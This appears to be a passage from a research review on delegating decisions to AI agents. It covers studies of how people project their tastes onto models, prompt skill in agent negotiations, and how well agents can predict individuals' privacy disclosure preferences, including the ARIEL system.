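In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On the bet in the table, people expected GPT-4o to take slightly more risk than they did, but it took far less.

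Participants also expected the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave a stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than other participants predicted. This held for a giving problem that participants had never faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI often did this about as much as others. In a later experiment with 300 new participants, people projected their tastes onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were more accurate.

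Inconsistent or careless answers make this kind of link look weaker than it is. He and colleagues corrected for this in the problems about risk and giving by using each person's answers to similar problems, which raised the estimates by 10% to 34%. On the usual statistical assumptions, this implies that noise made up 9% to 25% of the variation in people's choices. This is only indirect evidence of how inconsistent people are, since nobody answered the same question twice.

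In their delegation model, projection of this size can leave someone with moderately unusual tastes worse off than having no AI at all. If a woman's tastes are 1.5 away from the average, for example, she would lose 1.5², or 2.25, with an AI that suits the average user, and 1 by acting on a default. But if she projects 40% of the difference onto the AI, a typical amount in the experiment, she thinks its tastes are only 0.9 away from hers and expects to lose 0.9², or 0.81. She therefore delegates to the AI and loses more than twice what she would have lost with the default.

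GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap between its choices and people's is a poor guide to the gap for current models. He et al. expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different tastes make different guesses about the same choice, and those guesses can't all be right. This argument is weaker for an agent that learns from its user, since it will make different choices for different people. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment judged agents of this kind, built on newer models, and still misjudged which source of information had worked better.

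### Skill at instructing an agent

People who write better instructions may get better results from their agents. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) with a negotiation over a used Toyota. Each participant wrote prompts for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which then negotiated with other people's agents. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so $4,000 was at stake, and participants' bonuses depended on how much of it their agents secured. Participants could run practice negotiations before submitting their prompts.

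Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results, whereas in Ellis and Huang's lotteries two people could give their agents different instructions and both be right. *Agentic Interactions* reports that results were, if anything, more spread out when agents negotiated than when people negotiated directly. Measured characteristics of the people, such as personality and demographics, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. The text of the prompts explained 63%. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk Imas gave about the study, reports that who had written the prompt predicted 73%. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Switching to better models made little difference.

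The paper calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), however, suggests that instructions may matter less than the model. Over a week, agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. But an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than one running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12.

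The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude interviewed each employee and the researchers based the agent's instructions on the answers. No employee had to write a good prompt alone, which could have evened out differences in prompting skill. The employees were also a self-selected group at a company that makes AI models, and the study compared two of the company's own products.

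The employees couldn't easily tell when a weaker model represented them, either. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically for both models. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste but which he probably wouldn't have bought again himself.

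### From lotteries to disclosures

A lottery concerns only the person who plays it, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI in group negotiations, notes that nearly all the evidence on people working with AI comes from tasks of this kind, in which one person uses one system and nobody else affects the outcome. When Idris's agent fills in a form, the restaurant also affects the outcome, because it decides what to do with his number. He and colleagues' participants did give tokens to another person in some games, but that person was a randomly selected stranger with whom they had no relationship to protect.

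The new lotteries in Ellis and Huang's experiment were close variations on the old ones, and two of them were old pairs with the payments multiplied by ten. Disclosures may be harder to compare because, as contextual integrity implies, the right decision may depend entirely on the user's relationship with the recipient. Suppose an agent has 13 past disclosures to learn from and must decide whether to tell its user's manager about a diagnosis. Perhaps only one of the 13 involves the manager, and it may concern a holiday. The finding that two examples can work as well as a prompt probably won't carry over to decisions this varied. Tests that predict people's privacy decisions from their own earlier ones are a more direct check.

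In privacy decisions, it is also harder to say what the agent should match. Lottery players knew every payment and probability, so their choices are a reasonable standard for what they wanted. People often say one thing about privacy and choose another, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that such inconsistency makes evaluation harder because people's true preferences may be unclear. Ellis and Huang also chose a task in which safety training was unlikely to stop a model from following the user's preferences. In a privacy task, a model might refuse to pass on a friend's medical history even if its user wants it to.

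Instructions in words may work better for privacy than they did for lotteries. A rule such as "never give restaurants my number" covers a whole class of decisions, and few people could describe their attitude to risk so briefly. Users can also give reasons, such as Nadia's, that can't be seen in their past choices. But the lotteries differed only in their amounts and probabilities, while booking forms vary in ways no user can foresee.

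Claude could turn examples into text and lose very little, which seems to be the most useful result for privacy. An agent could do the same with past disclosures and show its user the summary. If it wrote "gives his number when the form requires it", Idris could change this to "looks for another restaurant when the form requires a number", a correction he couldn't make by looking through a list of old bookings. Without such a summary, his written instruction and his past bookings may contradict each other, and which one the agent follows could depend on whose model it runs.

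## Surveys and vignette studies: what people want an agent to share

Researchers mostly study what people want an agent to disclose by asking them about hypothetical situations. In a factorial vignette study, they write a short scenario and randomly vary a few of its features, such as who receives the information. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's answers.

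Suppose a survey asks whether an agent may pass on a user's details, and gets these (invented) rates of agreement:

| Recipient | Phone number | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | 80% | 30% |
| An advertiser | 20% | 10% |

On average, 55% agree when the recipient is a restaurant and 15% when it is an advertiser, a drop of 40 points. Asking about an address instead of a phone number lowers agreement by 50 points for the restaurant and 10 for the advertiser, an average of 30. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Contextual integrity implies that interactions should be common, because in this theory the appropriateness of an information flow depends on all five parameters together.

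These population percentages, like pooled ratings, don't show whether people disagree with each other or individuals give inconsistent answers, so researchers also need several answers from each person.

### Nine versions of a message

In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 169 adults in the United States. They used 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of test cases for agents in which sharing something would break a privacy norm. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the same message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability (how easily a reader could tell whom the message is about). Each participant saw about ten scenarios and said whether they would be comfortable with each version.

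In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of Nadia, who survived violence from a partner. In the vaguest version, they say only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. In the most revealing one, they name Nadia and say that she jogs in the park every morning, which she would not want anyone to pass on.

In roughly 72% of cases, people accepted some versions of a message and refused others. An agent that followed the norm by saying nothing would have held back many messages that people were comfortable with. People were less willing to accept messages that contained more detail or identified someone more clearly. When the message was about a third party, extra detail mattered most if the message was anonymous, because few people accepted messages that included a name, even with little detail.

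The researchers also randomly assigned each participant the role of sender, recipient or person the message was about. No role was more permissive overall, but recipients cared less than senders about whether a message named a third party. These results don't show how much it matters *who* the recipient is, because the researchers never varied whether the same message went to a friend or an employer. That difference could easily change what Idris or Nadia would want shared.

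### When an agent sends it

About half the participants imagined that the sender had handed the task to an AI agent, which would write and send the message automatically. Imagining an agent made people more cautious about messages that identified someone, but it didn't make them significantly less willing to accept messages in general.

When people wrote about themselves, naming them in the message made no clear difference to acceptance. When their agent wrote it, Guo and colleagues' estimates imply that naming them cut the odds of acceptance (the number of yeses for each no) by about 70%. For messages about other people, naming them cut a sender's odds of accepting to about a ninth of what they were for anonymous messages if a person sent the message, and to about a nineteenth if an agent did.

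Recipients also reacted to the agent, although they hadn't chosen to use one. Their acceptance of named messages was lower if an agent sent them, by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders shared their own information and by 13 to 15 points when the messages were about third parties. But recipients were 14 to 16 points more likely to accept detailed, anonymous messages about third parties if an agent sent them. The people the messages were about, who had the most to lose, showed no significant change. These comparisons were exploratory, so they need repeating.

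The result for people's own information is hard to interpret because a message from Jane's Messenger account identifies Jane whatever it says. To make an anonymous version, the language model had to describe her experience as if it were someone else's. In one scenario, the most identifiable version began by stating her name. Some participants may have objected to an agent speaking as them, which the study would have counted as an objection to disclosure.

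Each participant judged messages from either a person or an agent, not both. The study can therefore show that the average judgments differ, but not which people would judge an agent's messages differently from a person's. It does suggest that an agent shouldn't assume its user would let it send whatever the user has sent before.

### People differ more than these scenarios do

The same data show how much people differ from one another. For messages about someone else, the estimates imply that a typical participant in the sender's role would accept a typical message 45% of the time. A participant one standard deviation more permissive than average would accept it 71% of the time, and one equally far below average would accept it 22% of the time. The scenario mattered less than the person. The typical participant's rate would be 31% in a scenario one standard deviation below average in acceptability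 and 60% in one equally far above. This is partly because sharing broke a norm in every scenario. The scenario would probably have mattered more if the study had included ordinary disclosures, such as giving a restaurant a phone number.

Broad descriptions of a person didn't reveal much about what they found acceptable to share. People who scored one standard deviation above average on a questionnaire about their need for privacy accepted 15% of messages that named a third party, compared with 25% for people who scored one standard deviation below. For anonymous messages, the rates were almost the same, at 72% and 71%. Age and attitudes to AI had no significant effect. If Idris tells his agent that he is a private person, that gives the agent some reason to leave out names, but it isn't enough to predict which facts he would share.

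A person's past answers are also a limited guide to what they want shared. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement, the same person's answers in different scenarios scored an average of 0.64, and different people's answers in the same scenario scored 0.59. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent shouldn't decide what to disclose from a profile or past sharing alone.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), another version of their paper on whether humans can oversee agents, compared individual preferences with norms more directly, using six PrivacyLens scenarios. When the 300 participants wrote messages themselves, they included 26.5% of the details that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive, but only 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful to share. Sixty-four participants also objected to details that PrivacyLens hadn't labelled. An agent that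 followed the labels perfectly would have withheld some details its user was happy to share, and disclosed others the user objected to.

Participants also tended to see less harm in disclosing other people's information than their own. For example, they were less worried about a therapist's post about a patient's recovery than about a message to colleagues about their own money problems. Zhang, Guo and Li therefore think norms should take precedence over the user's preference when the information is about someone else.

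### Approving a draft that leaks

Participants compared their own message with the agent's draft before anyone had mentioned privacy. The agent's draft contained every detail that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive, and 48.0% of participants either preferred it or said both drafts were good.

The result shows how people react when a draft leaks, but not how often agents leak, because the researchers picked these drafts for their leaks. The models that wrote the drafts are also now old. Zhang, Guo and Li sorted 296 participants into six groups by their choice, reasons, trust in the agent and later ratings of the details.

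| Which draft they chose | Main reason | Later saw harm in the agent's draft? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Privacy | Yes | 28.3% |
| Their own | Sounding like themselves | Yes | 12.7% |
| Their own | Sounding like themselves | No | 7.3% |
| The agent's, or both | Usefulness | Yes | 21.3% |
| The agent's, or both | Usefulness | No | 19.3% |
| Varied | Rarely privacy | Yes, but had shared the same details themselves | 9.7% |

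A user's approval of a draft is weak evidence that they don't mind what it discloses. Of about 80 people who later saw no harm in the agent's draft, 58, or nearly three-quarters, had approved it by choosing it or calling both drafts good. But about 84 of the roughly 216 who did see harm, or 39%, had also approved it. If a user is as likely to mind as not, one such approval raises the probability that they don't mind from 50% to only 65%. An agent that needs to be 98% sure before it shares would need many independent approvals, and approvals from a user who skims every draft aren't independent.

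A rejection can mislead the agent too. The 60 people in the second and third rows turned down the agent's draft without giving privacy as a reason. One of them thought the agent's post lacked the excitement and realism of their own. If the agent concluded from this that the user wanted the trip dates left out, it would learn a preference the user never expressed.

Even so, 63.7% of participants wanted to review messages before the agent sent them. Users may value making the final decision even if they overlook things. Their approval gives the agent permission to send a message, but it is weak evidence that they wanted everything in it.

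The data in these scenarios was fictional, and participants might have read more carefully if the secrets had been their own. But they had just written a message for the same task, which may have made them more attentive than someone who sees only the agent's draft.

### Asking only when something looks sensitive

In a later experiment, the secrets did belong to the participants. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, asked 450 people for information relevant to a work meeting or a family trip, along with things they didn't want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then took part in a simulated group chat on their behalf. The researchers varied two features of the agent, giving nine combinations with 50 people each:

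- **Access:** the agent could use everything the participant had provided, only what they were willing to share, or nothing.
- **Autonomy:** the agent asked for approval before every message, asked only when a separate model detected something sensitive, or never asked.

Of the 150 people whose agent could use everything, 62.7% recognised that its messages contained something they had marked as private. The rest missed it, although they had written the information down minutes earlier.

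People whose agent asked only about risky messages felt more in control than people whose agent asked about every message, even though they had less say over what it sent. When the agent had full access, they also reported less concern about privacy (by 0.79 points on the survey's scale) and more trust (by 0.49 points). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests wear people out and that occasional ones direct their attention to what matters.

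They also report that this arrangement helped people notice leaks, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Of the 50 people in each group, 34 (68%) noticed leaks when the agent asked only about risky messages, 31 (62%) when it asked about every message and 29 (58%) when it never asked. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Feeling in control also helps little if the agent doesn't ask at the right moments. The researchers checked all 2,250 messages the agents had written and found that the detector had raised only three false alarms but had missed 61 leaks, about one in six. An agent that asks only when the detector finds something would send those messages without asking. The detector also used a general idea of what is sensitive and had no access to what the participant had marked. It would interrupt Marta and Idris at the same points in a conversation, even though only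 one of them might mind sharing the information.

The experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether people trust an agent more when it respects their preferences. Among people who approved every message, trust was 0.88 points higher when the agent could use only what they were willing to share than when it could use everything. But trust was higher by about as much, 0.97 points, when the agent knew nothing about them. People seem to have valued the absence of leaks, and the result doesn't show that they would trust an agent more for knowing what to share.

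### Privacy concern and willingness to delegate

People may not think about privacy when they decide whether to use an agent. Before seeing the leaking draft, only 15.3% of Zhang, Guo and Li's participants raised privacy as a concern about handing over tasks. They worried more about mistakes and about messages that didn't sound like them. After the researchers explained the privacy norms, the share who raised privacy rose to 36.7%.

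*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* compared privacy with other considerations in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, communication and personal finance, and rated how much of each task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel scored highest, at 2.40, and mental health lowest, at 1.51.

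A one-point increase in trust in the agent was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much of the task people wanted it to do. The corresponding increase was 0.07 points for expected savings and 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero, for concern about privacy.

Privacy may still affect delegation. The analysis compares people with the same level of trust in the agent, so if worrying about data makes someone trust the agent less, the estimate leaves out most of that effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can happen, since giving the agent access to private information lowered trust. The survey's analysis also compares tasks within the same area of life, so it can't show whether people delegate less in mental health because the whole area is sensitive.

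Expected savings had a clearer effect. People who expected to save more were more likely to pay for an agent and offered more for it. Privacy concern didn't affect whether people would pay, but among those willing to make a one-time payment, each extra point of concern was associated with an offer about 8% higher. Perhaps people find agents most valuable for tasks that happen to involve sensitive information.

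The survey also asked whether the agent might serve the provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. This matters for trust as Manzini and colleagues describe it, because their account includes the developer's motives. But the main analysis of delegation left this question out, so it can't show whether people who suspect the provider's motives delegate less.

People wanted the AI to do the entire task more often in communication (25.3% of answers) than in any other area. Sending messages is also one of the main ways an agent discloses information about its user.

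### What hypothetical answers leave out

Refusing a disclosure in a survey has no consequences. Guo and colleagues' participants could reject all nine versions of a message without anyone missing a booking or failing to get help, and they did so about 13% of the time. Their answers therefore contain information about sharing too much but almost none about sharing too little. An agent trained only on such answers would tend to withhold too much.

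Surveys also draw attention to details that users would otherwise have to notice themselves. Guo and colleagues highlighted the details and identifying words in every message and told participants to base their answers on them. Many of Zhang, Guo and Li's participants overlooked such details when nobody pointed them out. Answers given with highlighting are probably closer to an informed preference, and may therefore be a better target for an agent, but they are a poor predictor of what the same person would approve on a phone while distracted.

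These studies also don't show how stable people's answers are, because none of the surveys asked anyone about the same disclosure twice. A woman who accepts the version with her friend's name on Monday might refuse it on Thursday. Some of the differences between people may therefore be differences in mood or attention. Only the group chat used participants' own secrets, and its colleagues and relatives were simulated, so nobody had to face a real manager who now knew about the diagnosis.

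## Prediction tests: reproducing one person's privacy decisions

Before language models, researchers tested how well a program could predict a person's privacy decisions because they wanted to build "personal privacy assistants". As Flemings and colleagues recount, early assistants grouped smartphone users with similar preferences into profiles and used a person's profile to set their app permissions. Later ones predicted each decision from details such as the app and the permission it requested.

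This worked because phone apps can ask for only a short, fixed list of things. An agent keeps encountering new kinds of data, and an assistant trained on a fixed list needs retraining to handle each one. The older assistants also learned from many people's decisions, so users had to upload their privacy choices to a central collection. A language model can read a request it has never seen and work from one person's record of decisions.

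### Training an imaginary assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people in the United States use a website to train an imaginary assistant. For each task, such as retrieving last year's tax details, participants decided which data the assistant's tools could have, choosing from "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" and "never share". In a quarter of the 20 tasks, the assistant also asked for something the task didn't need. Every task carried a warning that this might happen.

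Of the participants, 97.0% shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91.1% withheld something necessary at least once. People often shared harmless-looking details whose purpose was unclear, such as the name of a Slack workspace, which they shared unnecessarily 88.9% of the time. They withheld a child's name in 65.1% of cases, passport information in 54.0% and a social security number in 46.3%.

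Misunderstanding explains some of the needless sharing. When people wrongly believed that a task needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time. But they also shared about 38% of the items they had correctly identified as unnecessary, perhaps because they didn't mind.

"Unnecessary" here means the item wasn't on the researchers' list of what each tool needs. By that standard, a father who refuses to give a booking site his child's name has made a mistake, but he may prefer to book some other way. Of the roughly 68 people who withheld their social security number, 25 had already named finance as an area where privacy worried them. An agent that entered the number anyway because the form required it would complete the task against the user's wishes.

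### Predicting from a few past answers

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor with two parts. The first is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, whose prompt contains a description of the person (age range, education, gender, experience with AI, attitude to privacy) and a list of their past decisions. The second uses collaborative filtering, the method shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. It finds participants who gave similar answers and predicts that this person will agree with them. When that prediction has high confidence, the system adds it to the language model's prompt.

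| Past tasks the predictor could see | Match rate | Refusals it got wrong | Approvals it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Providing one to four past tasks raised the match rate by 10.8 percentage points. Each task could involve several items of data, so the number of tasks understates the amount of information provided.

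Without a person's past decisions, the predictor did worse than always sharing, which would have matched 69.3% of the decisions (5,244 of 7,563). Knowing someone's age, education and general attitude to privacy therefore helped little, much as Guo and colleagues found with their questionnaire. With the full history, the predictor made about half as many errors as always sharing would have.

The test covered only answers of "always" and "never". On average, participants gave one of these answers to fewer than half of the requests, and for the rest they wanted the assistant to ask again. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions that people were ready to make permanently, which are probably easier to predict. In practice, an agent would first have to work out which decisions its user is ready to make permanently.

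The match rate also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one person it was 49.0%. This person usually shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused for social, financial and shopping ones. Although this pattern is easy to describe, the predictor seems to have carried answers over from one group of tasks to the other.

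Collaborative filtering may make predictions less accurate for people with unusual preferences. Its confident predictions were 99.5% accurate for the best-predicted fifth of people but 89.5% accurate for the worst-predicted fifth, and the language model tended to follow these predictions even when they were wrong. If most people who resemble Idris in other ways give restaurants their number, the system may predict that he would too, even if he wouldn't.

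### Predicting from a written statement

An agent could start from what a user writes instead of what the user has done. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues tested this with phone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025). They asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to write a privacy statement covering how comfortable they are sharing information, how they weigh privacy against convenience, what they consider sensitive and whom they trust. The same people then made 14,682 decisions about whether popular apps could access things such as their camera, contacts or location. Some requests named only the app and the permission, while others described what the person was doing when the app asked.

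Six language models that hadn't seen any statements agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests. They matched individuals less well. GPT-4o made the same decision as the person 66.5% of the time, compared with 56% for denying every request. Reading the person's statement raised GPT-4o's match rate to 70.4% and a Mistral model's from 67.4% to 69.9%.

Those average gains were small, but some participants' match rates rose or fell sharply. With GPT-4o, the lowest match rate for any participant fell from 38% to 22% when the model read the statements, while the highest rose from 90% to 100%. Across the two models, one person's match rate rose by about 55 percentage points and another's fell by about 33.

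Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained had usually made a sweeping statement and acted on it. One, for example, wrote that they grant every permission an app requests. Some of those who lost had also made sweeping statements but did the opposite, while others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Longer statements gave slightly better results, but length accounted for only about 3% of the variation between people. Asking specifically about phones worked no better than asking general questions.

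If Idris writes "keep my details private" but then gives most apps the data they request, an agent that reads his statement may match his decisions less often than one that ignores it. Whether the first agent is worse depends on which he stands by, the statement or the choices.

When the researchers also added eight of each person's own decisions to the prompt, the match rate fell by about one point. The model wrongly allowed fewer requests (by 5 to 7 points) but wrongly denied more (by 7 to 8 points). Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gain from a short history. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues' predictor also drew on similar users and their test left out undecided answers. Still, a few past decisions may not always help.

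### How ARIEL carries a decision over

A language model that reads a list of past decisions can draw any conclusion it likes from them. ARIEL, the system that Flemings and colleagues built, allows only conclusions that follow from a past decision by a fixed rule. It describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and works as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, a language model builds an ontology for each parameter except the subject, who is always the same. In ARIEL this is a ranked list of levels. Data types run from least to most sensitive, recipients from most to least trusted, senders from most to least authority, and transmission principles from the strongest safeguards and clearest purpose to the weakest. The model infers the rankings from the user's past decisions and fills the gaps with what people generally think.
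2. When a request comes in, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. The language model assigns the differing values to levels in the ontology.
4. ARIEL checks whether each past decision entails the same decision now. An approval carries over to requests at the same level or lower, and a refusal carries over to requests at the same level or higher.
5. Each past decision that carries over counts as one vote. ARIEL allows or denies the disclosure by majority. If there is a tie, or if nothing carries over, it escalates to the user.

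Let *R*′ be the past request and *R* the new one, and let *R* ≤ *R*′ mean that no parameter of *R* ranks higher than the same parameter of *R*′. If the user approved *R*′ and *R* ≤ *R*′, ARIEL counts a vote to approve *R*. If the user refused *R*′ and *R*′ ≤ *R*, it counts a vote to refuse *R*.

Suppose a user gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, and the bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so her approval carries over and ARIEL allows the disclosure. A refusal carries over to more sensitive data, so if she wouldn't give a hospital part of her number to make an appointment, ARIEL also refuses when the hospital asks for all of it.

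| The user's past decision | New request, otherwise identical | ARIEL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Allow |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Deny |
| Approved part of the number | The full number | Escalate |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Escalate |

A user can check any automatic decision by looking up the past requests and rankings behind it. When a language model decides on its own, its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. The models also scored lower when they were prompted to reason before using the user's history to judge a request.

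The rules are only as good as the rankings. One participant's ontology put all contact information on a single level. With a list like that, approving an email address for a restaurant would also approve a phone number, because a decision carries over between items on the same level. Idris happily gives out his email address, so this is exactly the mistake he wants to avoid. (If he had already refused the same restaurant his number, that refusal would count too, and the tie would send the request to him.)

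A single ranking also can't represent someone who is less willing to share their income than their social security number with a parent, but more willing with a friend. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

### How much of the accuracy comes from escalating

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two older surveys. One covered which data a smart-home voice assistant could pass on, to whom and why. The other covered students' information, for example whether a professor could tell parents about a student's grades. They gave ARIEL 60 answers from each of 500 people in the first survey and 302 in the second, and had it predict ten more from each person.

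They report an F1 score for approvals, which combines the share of the system's approvals that the person also made with the share of the person's approvals that the system also made. A perfect score is 100.

In the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 27.1 when it relied on its built-in privacy norms, 58.4 when its prompt listed the survey's main findings, and 79.0 when it was given the person's 60 past answers. This is the clearest evidence so far that individual history predicts what a person will accept better than general norms do. But the norms in the prompt were broad rules, such as that sharing bank details is inappropriate. A tougher comparison would be to use the most common answer to each question as the prediction for everyone, which might shrink the advantage of individual history.

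The paper's headline result is that ARIEL reduced the F1 error on approvals (the distance from a perfect score) by 40.6%, compared with a prompt that contained the user's history and let the model answer "undetermined". This was for GPT-5 on the student survey, where the score rose from 74.4 to 84.8, and was the largest reduction among the three large models tested. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, improved from 63.4 to 80.4 on the same survey, a reduction of about 46%. The scores exclude every request a system declined to decide. GPT-5 with the prompt declined about 2% of requests, while ARIEL escalated 47%.

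One can measure what the rules add by comparing ARIEL with a model that reads the same history but must always answer, scoring both only on the requests ARIEL decided.

| Survey and model | History prompt, all requests | History prompt, only requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL | Escalated by ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 24% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 24% |
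| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 24% |
| Students, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 44% |
| Students, GPT-5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 47% |
| Students, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 47% |

On the smart-home requests that ARIEL decided, it scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher than the ordinary prompt, and on the student requests 2.2 to 5.4 points higher. Most of ARIEL's advantage therefore comes from identifying which requests can be decided from the history. That is still useful, because the models were bad at this on their own, but it has to be weighed against the interruptions.

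With 20 past answers instead of 60, ARIEL's approval score on the smart-home survey fell by 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for the prompt that allowed "undetermined". But ARIEL decided far fewer requests, because fewer past requests were similar enough to compare. A new user with no past decisions would have to answer every request.

The confident predictions in the other two studies involve the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage. When Wu and colleagues accepted only predictions above a strict confidence threshold, the match rate rose to 94.4%, but the system decided only 25.9% of the requests. Collaborative filtering alone, which copies the decisions of similar people, reached 95.8% on 27.3% of the requests. Since it worked at least as well as the combined system, many of these requests were probably ones on which most people agree.

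Groschupp and colleagues report a setting at which their assistant never allowed anything the user had denied. It had to be completely confident to allow a request but only 50% confident to deny one. At this setting, it decided 64.3% of requests, and 70.4% of those decisions matched the user's. Their other results imply that without any thresholds, the assistant denied about 65% of requests, and about 70% of those denials matched the user's decisions. The figures are so close that the assistant must have been denying nearly everything it decided at the strict setting. The lack of leaks is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because any agent can avoid leaks by denying requests.

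### When past decisions are the wrong standard

All three studies score a system by how well it reproduces people's choices. But people may regret some of those choices, and an agent that matched every answer in Wu and colleagues' study would keep sharing workspace names with tools that didn't need them.

After making their own decisions, people in the phone study saw some of the personalised model's decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. In 611 cases, the model had allowed a request the person had denied, or denied one the person had allowed. After reading the reasons, people agreed with the model in 48.6% of these cases, disagreed in 42.1%, and were unsure in the rest. They were much more willing to switch from allowing a request to denying it than the other way round. They accepted the model's answer 60% of the time when it denied a request they had allowed, but 27%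 of the time when it allowed one they had denied.

Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the explanations were right or merely persuasive. The content probably mattered, because the two rates should have been closer if people had accepted any fluent explanation. But people may readily agree with a privacy warning in a survey, where losing a feature has no consequences. A better test would show some participants an argument for the opposite decision and count how many accepted it.

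The results depend heavily on the standard used. For requests without a described situation, the personalised GPT-4o matched 71.0% of people's first decisions. Counting disagreements in which people would switch to the model's decision as successes raises its estimated success rate to 86.9%. This adjustment can only raise the score, because it never subtracts decisions that the person and the model both got wrong. When the two initially agreed, people approved of the decision 99.4% of the time. Yet participants granted about 45% of the requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, so some of those agreements were probably shared mistakes. A developer targeting this score could also raise it by making the explanations more persuasive.

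Some past decisions contradict each other. One person in the smart-home survey refused to share bank details with a finance app when the purpose was making transactions, but accepted the same disclosure when the question gave no purpose. ARIEL predicted a refusal for the question without a purpose, which seems reasonable but counted as an error. Of 20 ARIEL errors that Flemings and colleagues examined, five came from contradictions like this one. Ten came from incorrect rankings, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the person's history, and five came from assigning a value to the wrong level.

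As with the lotteries, nobody answered the same question twice, so the highest possible match rate is unknown. The phone study gives some indication of it. Some Android users reported which permissions they had actually granted, and in the survey they allowed the same app the same permission in 77.3% of 472 cases, but in only 63.8% of the cases involving the camera. The survey decisions were hypothetical, and people may have granted the real permissions months earlier, so their preferences may also have changed. Even so, a model that predicted the survey answers perfectly would have denied more than a fifth of the permissions these users had actually granted.

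The questions in the student survey were about what others may do with a student's information, so the answers show what each person considers acceptable for students in general. An agent could predict these answers well and still be wrong about what that person wants done with their own grades. Neither survey included questions about AI agents acting for the user, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that people's answers can change when an agent does the sharing.

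### Counting errors by what they cost

Match rates and F1 scores don't weight errors by the harm they do. The F1 score for approvals even falls more when the system withholds something the user wanted to share than when it shares something the user wanted to keep private.

Wu and colleagues' error rates allow a rough calculation of the harm. At a match rate of 85.1%, their predictor wrongly shared about 350 items and wrongly withheld about 780. Suppose, as in the ask-or-act rule, that each item wrongly shared counts as 10 units of harm, each item wrongly withheld as 1 and each question as 0.2.

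| What the agent does | Wrongly shared | Wrongly withheld | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shares | 2,319 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Never shares | 0 | 5,244 | 0.69 |
| Follows the predictor | about 350 | about 780 | 0.57 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the predictor is only slightly better than an agent that never shares anything, and asking every time is better than both if the user answers carefully. The predictor beats asking only if wrongly sharing is less than about twice as bad as wrongly withholding. Even the confident predictions, which are 94.4% accurate, would lose about 0.21 per decision if their errors had the same mix, which is no better than asking. Asking becomes less attractive if users get tired of questions, but 85% accuracy still doesn't show that the agent is safe to act unsupervised.

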